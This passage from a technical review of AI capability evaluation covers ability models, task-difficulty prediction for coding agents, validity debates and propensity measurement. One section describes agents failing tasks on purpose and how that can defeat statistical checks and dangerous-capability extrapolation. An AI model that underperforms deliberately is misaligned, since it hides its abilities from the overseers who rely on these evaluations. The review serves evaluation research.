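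This does not settle whether abilities can help, because the formula combines them poorly. In the first section's example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 is given an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, and should fail because its second ability is too low. The four margins between ability and demand give probabilities of 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Without the term for guessing, the ordinary average is 0.67, the mean with *r* = 0.25 is 0.57 and the geometric mean is 0.52, so every setting makes success more likely than failure. The product of the four probabilities is 0.07. With 18 abilities, a mean would dilute a single serious weakness even more.

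The guessing term causes a second problem. It is 0 for a fully open-ended question, which makes the geometric mean (*r* = 0) 0 as well. If the researchers used the formula as printed, this setting predicts certain failure on every such question, however able the subject is. That would help explain why its calibration is worst for the strongest models. With *r* = 0.25, predictions for these questions can't exceed (18/19)⁴, or about 0.81. A layout that estimated the weight of each margin, and let guessing raise the chance of success but never lower it, might well do better.

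The formula is more useful for comparing sets of tags, and the comparison suggests that the choice of tags matters as well as the quality of the grader. The grader, GPT-4o, captures the meaning of questions far better than GloVe does, so any tags it produced might have beaten the embeddings in the earlier results. Zhou and colleagues therefore put tags from two other classification schemes into the same formula, again with *r* = 0.25. The 18 demands gave an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.700 for Bloom's taxonomy, which educators use to sort questions by the kind of thinking they require, and 0.671 for a scheme of six types of language-model task.

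Adding results from other language models helped no more than the ability formula did. Zhou and colleagues trained a single forest on all 15 language models, with the model's name as an extra input. It had 15 times as much data as a forest trained on one language model, but its AUROC was about the same, at 0.838 on random questions and 0.735 on new benchmarks. Each language model already had about 16,000 results of its own, so the others' results probably added little.

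### Predicting which coding tasks an agent will solve

Agents rarely have 16,000 results each, because every attempt is expensive, so sharing information between agents is more useful. Ge and colleagues' model for coding agents does this by combining ability estimates with direct prediction. It predicts a task's difficulty from its features and adds separate ability numbers for the language model and the scaffold.

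The table gives its AUROC on held-out tasks from four benchmarks. The last row is for a Rasch model fitted to all the results, including the held-out ones. It shows roughly how well any model with one ability per agent and one difficulty per task could do.

| Predictor | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average success rate | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
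| Ability and predicted difficulty | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| Rasch model fitted to all results | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

The task features close 30% to 54% of the gap between the agent's average and the Rasch model. Much of this gain depends on information that only a benchmark's designer has. On SWE-bench Verified, task grades from a language model with access to only the problem statement produced an AUROC of 0.786, which rose to 0.845 when the model also had the code repository, the tests and the reference solution. A user who wants to know whether an agent can fix a new bug has no reference solution, so 0.786 is closer to what that user could expect.

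The predictions are less accurate for a benchmark that no agent has attempted. Ge and colleagues trained the model on three benchmarks and tested it on the fourth.

| Predictor | SWE-bench Pro held out | GSO held out |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's average success rate | 0.571 | 0.637 |
| Embeddings | 0.667 | 0.724 |
| Grades | 0.696 | 0.743 |
| Grades and embeddings | 0.674 | 0.719 |
| Rasch-type model fitted to all results | 0.913 | 0.912 |

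Adding embeddings to the grades made predictions worse on both new benchmarks. It had improved them, from 0.743 to 0.763, on held-out SWE-bench Pro tasks when the training data included other tasks from that benchmark. The embeddings probably contain details specific to each benchmark, much as the GloVe embeddings did.

The ability estimates are most useful for predicting how a new combination of a known language model and a known scaffold will perform. These predictions had an AUROC of 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, about 0.02 and 0.01 below a Rasch model fitted to all the results. A baseline that predicted each task's average success rate among other agents scored 0.852 and 0.839. An assessor trained on one agent's results could not make these predictions, because the new agent has no results to train on.

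The estimates also reduce the number of tasks needed to test a new combination. Ge and colleagues used the predicted ability as the prior in an adaptive test of 30 held-out agents. Before the first task, the prediction's average error was 0.79 on the ability scale. An evaluator who started with a vague prior and chose tasks at random needed about ten tasks to reach the same accuracy. After about 40 tasks, the choice of prior no longer mattered.

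All of this requires both the language model and the scaffold to appear in the training data. It also assumes that a scaffold changes the ability of every language model by the same amount. Ge and colleagues warn that this may stop being true as developers train models together with their own specialised scaffolds.

### Why a high AUROC may contain no information about the tasks

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) extended this work from four coding benchmarks to 17 benchmarks in areas such as web navigation, mathematics and office work. Rollouts are an agent's attempts at a task. The main data set contains 5,230 tasks and 497 agents. A Rasch model fitted to the results reached an AUROC of 0.937.

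That figure measures fit, because the AUROC was computed on the same agent results that the fitting procedure had used to set each task's difficulty. It shows that one number per agent and one per task summarise the table well. It does not show how well anyone could predict results on a new task, because the Rasch model has no difficulty estimate for that task.

Even on held-out tasks, an AUROC that pools several agents can be misleading, because the success and the failure it compares may come from different agents. If agent *a* succeeded on task *t* and agent *a*′ failed on task *t*′, the success has the higher prediction when

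$$\theta_a - \theta_{a'} > \hat\beta_t - \hat\beta_{t'},$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the predicted difficulty. If the predictor gives every task the same difficulty, the right-hand side is always 0 and only the agents' abilities matter. Suppose that one agent passes 90% of its tasks, another passes 10%, and both make the same number of attempts. Most successes then come from the strong agent and most failures from the weak one, so predicting each agent's average gives an AUROC of 0.90 without any information about the tasks.

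Krsteski and Meyer measured this effect on their own data by replacing the fitted difficulties and keeping the fitted abilities.

| Difficulty given to each task | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Its own fitted difficulty | 0.937 |
| The average for its benchmark | 0.806 |
| The same number for every task | 0.715 |
| The fitted difficulty of a random other task | 0.610 |

This explains why the agent's average, which treats all tasks alike, still reached about 0.7 in the tests by Ge and colleagues. Their AUROC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified should be compared with 0.718, not 0.5. The assessors of Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem because each AUROC covers one subject. But if some benchmarks are much easier than others, an assessor can still raise its AUROC by recognising which benchmark a question comes from. This is another reason to give more weight to the results on new benchmarks.

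To measure what their own features contribute, Krsteski and Meyer rescaled the difficulties within each benchmark and checked how well the difficulties predicted by ridge regression agreed in rank with the fitted ones.

| Features | Rank correlation, held-out tasks | Rank correlation, held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task's text | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Embeddings | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Entropy | 0.19 | 0.14 |
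| All features | 0.40 | 0.23 |

The entropy features measure uncertainty. A language model writes out its reasoning about a task without attempting it, and a smaller model reads this text and predicts each next word. The more evenly the smaller model spreads its probability over the possible words, the higher the entropy. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that calculating their features takes 25 times fewer tokens than letting agents attempt each task ten times.

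A rank correlation of 0.4 is useful but weak. In a separate comparison with slightly higher correlations, ridge regression was used to pick the harder of two tasks from the same benchmark, which guessing would get right half of the time. It was right 68% of the time when its training data included other tasks from that benchmark, and 60% of the time when it did not.

The researchers also suggest looking for faulty tasks among those whose fitted difficulty differs greatly from the predicted one. In one of their two examples from SWE-bench Verified, the task turned out much harder than predicted, and an audit by OpenAI had found that its description left out necessary information. In the other, the task turned out easier than predicted, and the audit had found signs that models had seen it in training. But the predicted difficulty was 0.05 for both tasks, so the prediction added nothing here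 to the fitted difficulties, which already showed that one task was hard and the other fairly easy. The idea may work, but it needs a test on many audited tasks.

### Predicting a new model from its benchmark profile

The remaining case is a language model that has never worked as an agent. In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how well 15 language models would do at banking tasks in τ²-Bench, where an agent must serve a simulated customer while following the bank's rules. They described each model by a *foundational profile* of seven scores from tests outside the agent environment, including knowledge, reasoning and the use of long documents. They also had AI systems grade the recorded conversations on seven *operations*, including planning, choosing actions and recovering from errors.

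The researchers fitted a ridge regression and held out one family of models at a time, such as all the Claude models. They report Q², which is R-squared computed on the held-out predictions, with the average of the training models as the baseline.

| Inputs | Q² | Average error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the other models | 0 | 8.5 |
| Foundational profile | 0.38 | 6.9 |
| Operation profile | 0.70 | 4.8 |
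| Both | 0.73 | 4.6 |

Only the foundational profile gives a forecast, because the operation scores come from the same conversations as the rewards they predict and are available only after the agent has done the tasks. Their high Q² mostly shows that agents which plan and act well also finish more tasks. The forecast reduced the average error by 1.6 points, and even that improvement is uncertain because it is based on 15 models from eight families in a single domain.

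Guo and colleagues also predicted each model's overall operation score from its foundational profile. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest predicted score of all 15 models, 68.5, but its observed score was 54.8, the second lowest. The three Claude models each scored 5 to 8 points above their predictions. A model's test scores may therefore show that it has the knowledge and reasoning a task needs without showing how reliably it uses them over a long interaction. The profile's seven scores are also averages over whole benchmarks, so an ability profile based on demand tags might predict better, but Guo and colleagues did not test one.

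### Fixed curves and flexible predictors

A linking function is an assumption about how success depends on a demand. If the assumption is right, the evaluator needs less data and can predict results for demands outside the range of the data. A flexible predictor such as a random forest makes weaker assumptions, so it can find patterns the evaluator didn't anticipate, but it has to learn how success depends on the demands from the results alone.

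Suppose a hypothetical agent reaches 98% of rewards at 2 metres, 95% at 4, 88% at 6, 73% at 8 and 50% at 10, the longest distance in the data. A decision tree splits the distances into intervals and predicts the average result in each. Its last interval has no upper limit, so it makes the same prediction for every longer distance as for 10 metres, while a logistic curve fitted to the same results predicts that the success rate keeps falling.

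| Distance in metres | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Logistic curve | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Within the data, the curve and the tree predict equally well. Beyond 10 metres, the curve is right if the agent keeps getting worse with distance. But suppose the agent can walk any distance in the open and cannot get around walls. If half of the rewards at 10 metres and beyond are behind walls, its success rate stays at 50% and the tree is right. We cannot tell from the results up to 10 metres which will happen. A random forest also levels off, because it averages many trees.

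The curve has a clearer advantage when results are scarce. If an interval of the tree contains only five results, an estimated success rate of 50% has a standard error of 22 percentage points. The logistic curve has only two unknowns, the agent's limit and the steepness, and every result helps to estimate both.

A measurement layout with the wrong linking function can fail to use information in the data. The layout's Brier score was 0.222 for the simulated agent with the pull to the left. Predicting the agent's success rate for each of the reward's three positions would have scored about 0.17 if the positions were equally common, as the agent's overall average suggests. A decision tree with the position as an input would easily have found those three rates.

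Krsteski and Meyer's data give some evidence of the trade-off. They used the same 217 features with four methods and again measured the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty.

| Method | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Ridge regression | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| XGBoost | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Random forest | 0.48 | 0.13 |

The random forest was the best method on familiar benchmarks but the worst on new ones, where linear regression was best. The results varied widely between benchmarks, with standard deviations of 0.20 to 0.26, so a different set of benchmarks could change the ranking of the methods.

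In the study by Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, the random forest beat logistic regression on new benchmarks too, most likely because the two studies used different features. Nearly all of Zhou and colleagues' 19 tags measure something that tends to make questions harder, so even a flexible method had few chances to learn patterns that don't carry over to new benchmarks. Krsteski and Meyer's 217 features include embeddings and details of each benchmark, which give a random forest many more such chances. Good demand tags may therefore supply some of the structure that a measurement layout would otherwise get from its linking functions.

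A random forest on demand tags is the better choice for prediction when an evaluator has thousands of results from one subject and the new items are much like the old ones. An ability model is worth trying when there are only dozens of results, when the subject is a new combination of known parts, or when the new tasks will be more demanding than any in the data. Holding out random items does not test the last case, and holding out a whole benchmark changes many features at once. A more direct test would fit both kinds of model to items with demands of 0 to 3 and compare their predictions for items at levels 4 and 5.

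## When does an inferred ability say something true about the agent?

An ability estimate can predict an agent's results and still describe the agent wrongly, as it did for the simulated agents that lacked object permanence but nearly always found the reward. Researchers disagree about what an ability estimate represents, and how serious the mistake is depends on that.

### A cause, a disposition or a summary

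The psychologist Denny Borsboom and his coauthors Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden take the most demanding view. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), they argue that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, a score can predict an attribute without measuring it. For example, children's shoe sizes predict their vocabulary because both grow with age, but vocabulary has no effect on shoe size.

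Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, treat a capability as a disposition, a property defined by what would happen under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. An evaluator can measure its fragility by finding the force at which it breaks, and would similarly measure a capability by raising the demands of a task and recording how the chance of success changes. The disposition must have a causal basis in the system, but the evaluator doesn't need to know the mechanism.

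On the third view, an ability is just a convenient summary of past results, worth keeping as long as it predicts new ones.

| View | What "a navigation ability of 20 metres" means | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Real cause | Something in the agent makes it reach or miss distant rewards, and the estimate tracks it | Changing that part of the agent leaves its results the same |
| Disposition | Under stated conditions, the agent would reach about half of the rewards at 20 metres | Moving rewards from 15 to 25 metres makes no difference |
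| Summary | The number predicts results on items like those in the test | The average score predicts them just as well |

The dispositional view suits measurement layouts best, because the abilities they infer have the same units as the demands. It also shows why it was a mistake to attribute "object permanence" to the simulated agents. They were disposed to find hidden rewards that stayed where they were last visible, but object permanence also covers rewards that roll away in the dark.

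Voudouris and colleagues argue that item response theory does not measure capabilities when scores are its only input. One reason they give is that an agent's estimate shifts when other agents are added to the data, although its capability stays the same. This proves less than they suggest, because a pupil's height relative to the class average also changes when a tall pupil joins, and height is still a real property. Their other reason is stronger. A difficulty estimated from failures does not show which conditions an evaluator would have to change to make the item easier. They accept that a theory of the task can provide this information, and they exempt Fischer's model from their criticism.

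Burden and colleagues claim that measurement layouts do not "reify" latent variables, that is, turn a product of the statistics into a thing inside the agent. This is partly right. In factor analysis, a researcher extracts a dimension from correlations across a population and then names it, while the abilities in a layout have names and units before any results are collected. But a layout returns a value for every ability in the graph, whatever the agent is like. Layouts assigned a visual ability even to the simulated agent that passed items at random, and object permanence to the fraudsters. Choosing the names in advance is therefore not enough to prevent reification, and the analyst also has to treat each name as a hypothesis that further tests could reject.

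### Is fitting a model the same as measuring?

Uher (2025) argues in *Statistics is not measurement* that statistical analysis is not enough for measurement, because it finds relations among data regardless of what the data represent. Software would process the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in the same way whether they stood for shoe sizes or hand gestures. Measurement also needs a traceable link between the data and the thing under study, which researchers have to establish when they produce the data. In Uher's view, psychometrics lacks this link, so its numbers can be used for prediction but cannot justify conclusions about people's minds. She cites Borsboom's call to grant "a serious ontological status to variables" as an example of confusing a model with reality.

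If an analyst swapped the labels "navigation" and "vision" in the Animal-AI measurement layout and left the formulas alone, every predicted probability would stay the same, so the layout's fit to the data is not evidence for one set of labels over the other.

The best reply is that evaluators create the link when they build and score the items. For example, an evaluator places the reward 20 metres away, and the agent either reaches it or doesn't. Uher mainly criticises rating scales, where researchers code "agree" as 4 and "neither agree nor disagree" as 3, as if one were more of something than the other, a problem that distances in metres don't have. Voudouris and colleagues require evaluators to define demands independently of performance. They also point out that early thermometer makers made progress despite mistaken theories of heat, because they stated their assumptions and could correct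 them.

The reply works well for metres, seconds and the number of digits in a sum. It is much weaker when a language model grades a question 3 for "metacognition". That grade is a judgement about a text, and it takes further argument to show that levels 1, 2 and 3 are evenly spaced.

### The same answers under different theories of capability

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that every reported score already assumes a theory of capability. Someone who reports accuracy assumes that capability is the expected share of correct answers. Someone who fits an item response model assumes a latent trait that determines the chance of success on each question. They add a complication that affects both theories, which is that language models react to wording. In their accuracy model, the score on question *i* is

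$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + \epsilon_i,$$

where θ*ᵢ* is the model's true accuracy on the question, *s*(*xᵢ*) is the effect of the particular wording and ε*ᵢ* is random error. With only one wording per question, the data cannot separate the first two terms. An expected score of 0.6 could be a true accuracy of 0.7 and an unlucky wording, or 0.5 and a lucky one.

In one experiment, seven small open-weight language models answered questions from eight tasks, such as spotting sarcasm and finding rhymes, in the original wording and in 20 variants. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task, accuracy on the original wording differed systematically from accuracy on the variants, by up to 15 percentage points. The direction of the difference was unpredictable. On the rhyming task, a Llama model scored lower with the original wording than with the variants, while a Qwen model scored higher.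 On a task about causal judgement, the smaller of two Gemma models did better with the original wording and the larger one did better with the variants. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were steadier, but still had gaps of up to 8 points on film recommendations.

The average over variants is the true accuracy only if the variants represent the ways people would actually ask the question. Jo and Wilson assumed that they do in the first version of the paper. In a later version, they make the safer claim that the variants are a test of robustness and that the truth is unknowable.

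They then estimated the seven models' accuracy and their ability, using an adaptive test with a two-parameter model for ability. The two methods mostly ranked the models in the same order but gave different gaps between them. On the sarcasm task, one Qwen model came first by both methods, but the ability estimates put it much further ahead. Jo and Wilson attribute the larger lead to its success on harder questions. That can happen in an adaptive test, where models answer different questions. On a fixed set of questions, though, a correct answer to a hard question counts for more only if the question discriminates well.

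The ability method needed only 4% to 27% of the questions to reach similar standard errors, but part of this reduction may not be real. The printed formula counts 20 variants of a question as 20 independent results. One question with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty equal to the model's ability would therefore contribute an information of 20 × 0.25 = 5, which alone gives a standard error of 0.45. But a model that misunderstands the sarcastic remark will probably fail most of the variants together. For their accuracy estimates, Jo and Wilson avoid this problem by resampling whole questions with all their variants, which gives wider and more realistic intervals. Some of the apparent separation between models could therefore come from error bars that are too narrow rather than from the difference between the two theories.

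### What goes wrong with AI systems

Memorising items inflates an agent's ability estimate, and it leaves signs in the results if the agent has memorised only some of the items. Suppose an agent has an ability of 2 and remembers the answers to a quarter of a benchmark's open-ended items, spread evenly over the demand levels.

| Demand | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success without memorised answers | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
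| Success with a quarter memorised | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

The success rate levels off near 25% when it should fall towards zero. An agent would not guess the answers to open-ended problems that often, though a guessing parameter could reproduce the pattern. Writing new items with the same demands is a better check. At demand 4, the agent would pass about 17 of 50 old items and 6 of 50 new ones. Jo and Wilson suggest that rewording items can get round contamination. Changing the facts so that the correct answer changes is a stricter test, because a model may still give a memorised answer to a reworded question. This test is essential if the whole benchmark has leaked, because the agent then passes everything and its results look like those of a very able agent.

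Dependent items mainly distort the error bars. Results within groups of related items agree more often than they would if the items were independent. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on each of 69 items that form 23 groups of three. If the results were independent, about six groups would have three identical results. Eighteen such groups would mean that the items share causes of success or failure. The analyst should then resample whole groups or give each group its own error term.

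Changing the prompt, scaffold or budget raises a different problem, because it can change the subject being measured. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to putting a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is still fragile, but the box and glass together survive a fall. An evaluator therefore has to state the scaffold, system prompt and token limit behind an estimate. To find out how much the setting matters, the evaluator can run the same items under each setting and compare a model with one ability per agent to a model with one ability per agent and setting. If the separate abilities predict held-out results better, the single estimate combined different abilities. If the budget is too small, failures cluster on long tasks and end when the agent hits the limit. Doubling the budget would then raise success on the long tasks and hardly affect the short ones.

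Ability is hardest to infer when an agent doesn't show what it can do, either because it refuses or because it fails on purpose. Refusals are easy to find if the evaluator records them separately from failed attempts. Evaluators can sometimes detect deliberate failure from odd patterns, such as an agent failing easy items about one subject while passing harder items about another. On 100 four-option questions, guessing gives about 25 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 4.3. An agent that gets only 10 right is probably recognising correct answers and avoiding them, unless the wrong options are unusually tempting.

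An agent could deliberately fail every item with a demand above 2 and pass the rest. Its results would fit a layout perfectly, and no statistical check on them would reveal its real ability. To detect this, the evaluator has to change the agent's incentives while keeping the demands fixed, for instance by varying what they tell the agent about the consequences of a high score. A change in the success rate would show that demands alone do not explain the results. If the rate stays the same, the agent may still be holding back in both conditions, so a low estimate is weaker evidence of low ability than a high estimate is of high ability.

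Voudouris and colleagues propose a way to estimate dangerous capabilities that nobody can test directly. They would measure how an agent's success varies with demands on harmless tasks that share the structure of the dangerous ones, then extrapolate. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining demands common to both kinds of task. The method would also fail if the agent held back on the harmless tasks.

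### Traits for which more is not better

An agent may fail a task it has the ability to do because it is too cautious or too reckless. Such tendencies are called *propensities*. The logistic curves of earlier sections cannot describe them because those curves assume that a higher level never lowers the chance of success. A very risk-averse agent turns down good bets and a very risk-seeking one accepts bad bets, so the agent needs a level in between.

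Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give each item an "ideal band" with a lower limit *bₗ* and an upper limit *bᵤ*. The chance of success is a product of two logistic functions, one for each limit:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{\sigma\big(a'(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u-\theta)\big)}{\sigma(a'r)^2}, \qquad a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1.$$

Here θ is the agent's propensity, *a* is the slope and *r* is half the width of the band. The denominator makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band, and the adjusted slope *a*′ keeps it near 0.5 at the limits, even for narrow bands. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model, so an ability is the special case in which a higher θ never lowers the probability.

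One of their test items offers a choice of $500 for certain, $400 for certain, or a 75.2% chance of $515. The best choice is the certain $500. GPT-4.1 annotated the items using rubrics that run from −3 (extremely risk-seeking) to +3 (extremely risk-averse), and it gave this item a band from −1 to 3. With a slope of 1, the formula gives these predictions.

| Propensity θ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
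|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

The left half makes sense, since a reckless agent would take the gamble, but the right half doesn't, because no amount of risk aversion should make an agent reject the larger certain sum. The upper limit is 3 only because the rubric ends there. Unless the code treats such limits specially, the formula predicts failures that would never happen, and an infinite upper limit would describe this item better.

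Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether the estimates respond to deliberate changes in the trait. They ran twelve language models under seven system prompts, ranging from an absolute preference for one extreme to an absolute preference for the other, and estimated each model's propensity from its answers. The instructed and estimated levels correlated at 0.9 or higher for most models and traits. This is good evidence that the estimates reflect a real property of the prompted systems, although the prompts nearly determine the answers to these items.

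Some individual estimates are much less convincing, which the correlations alone don't show. Llama 3.2 had a risk propensity of −2.79 without a system prompt and −0.27 when the prompt told it to pursue the maximum possible gain at all costs. The second fit had a pseudo-R-squared of 0.05, so the ideal-band model explained almost none of those answers. When GPT-4o received the most introverted prompt, its estimate was 1.44 ± 1.96, on the extraverted side of the scale, with a pseudo-R-squared of 0.

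The researchers then tested whether propensities improve predictions. They used 360 reading questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text, so an overconfident model would invent answers and a timid one would withhold them. They prompted each of ten language models to be timid, neutral or overconfident, and trained random forests on Zhou and colleagues' 18 demand tags, with and without propensity tags. The table gives the average AUROC.

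| System prompt | 18 demands | Plus overconfidence tag | Plus all four propensity tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 0.686 | 0.703 | 0.689 |
| Neutral | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| Overconfident | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.689 |

The extra tags never raised the AUROC by more than 0.02. On six further benchmarks that by design had nothing to do with propensities, the tags raised it by 0.019 when the researchers held out a whole benchmark (*p* = 0.0068) and by 0.0015 when they held out random items (*p* = 0.38). An improvement on unfamiliar benchmarks is more useful, but the test behind the first *p*-value treats twelve models as independent, even though several belong to the same families and all answered the same questions.

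Romero-Alvarado and colleagues conclude that propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on other tasks. The forests don't directly support that conclusion, because their inputs are item tags and don't include a model's estimated propensity. A direct test would estimate θ from the risk items, put it into the ideal-band formula and compare the predictions with results on new tasks.

### How to test an ability claim

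Suppose an evaluator claims that an agent misses distant rewards because its navigation ability is 20 metres. The evaluator should first write down the agent, including its scaffold and time limit, and the conditions under which the claim should hold. After fitting the layout, the evaluator should check that it predicts held-out items better than the agent's average does, and that the posterior for navigation is clearly narrower than the prior.

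An analyst can use a *posterior predictive check* to find patterns in the agent's results that the fitted layout cannot produce. The analyst draws profiles from the posterior, simulates results for the same items and compares them with the real ones. Suppose the simulations contain about one failure in 60 items with a reward nearby, but the agent failed nine, all with the reward behind glass. This mismatch shows that the layout is missing a demand, even though the overall success rate may still match because the noise level can absorb a few odd failures.

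Next, the analyst needs a rival explanation that could produce the same results. For example, the agent might be able to walk any distance but run out of time at about 20 metres. A layout with a speed and a time limit might fit just as well, because travel time rises with distance. Even if one layout predicted held-out items of the same kind better, that would not show which explanation is right. Extending the time limit would distinguish them, because the agent should start to reach the distant rewards if time is the problem and still miss them if navigation is.

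The evaluator can also fit the layout to results for rewards up to 18 metres away and record its predictions for longer distances before testing the agent on them. If one metre counts as one unit of margin, the predicted success rate at 22 metres is 12%. If the agent then reached half of the rewards at that distance, the curve would be wrong, even if it fitted the results at shorter distances well.

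The most direct test changes only one demand. In each of 30 arenas, the evaluator runs the agent with the reward at 18 metres and again at 20. The layout predicts success rates of 88% and 50%, a gap large enough to detect with 30 pairs. In another 30 pairs, the evaluator changes only the colour of the walls, which should not affect success. If colour matters as much as distance, the inferred "navigation ability" partly reflects the agent's reaction to colour. When the layout includes several abilities, the same design can test whether each demand draws on the intended one. For example, a longer wait before the agent may move should require more memory but no more navigation ability.

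These tests all examine how the agent behaves when the task changes, so passing them supports the dispositional view. Borsboom's view requires evidence that the ability causes the results, and the evaluator has to change the agent to get it. Scaffolds make this unusually easy. If an agent keeps its notes in a file, the evaluator can delete the file between steps and estimate the profile again. The memory estimate should fall, and the estimates for abilities that don't depend on the notes should stay the same. If the memory estimate doesn't change, either the agent wasn't using its notes or the estimate was measuring something other than memory.
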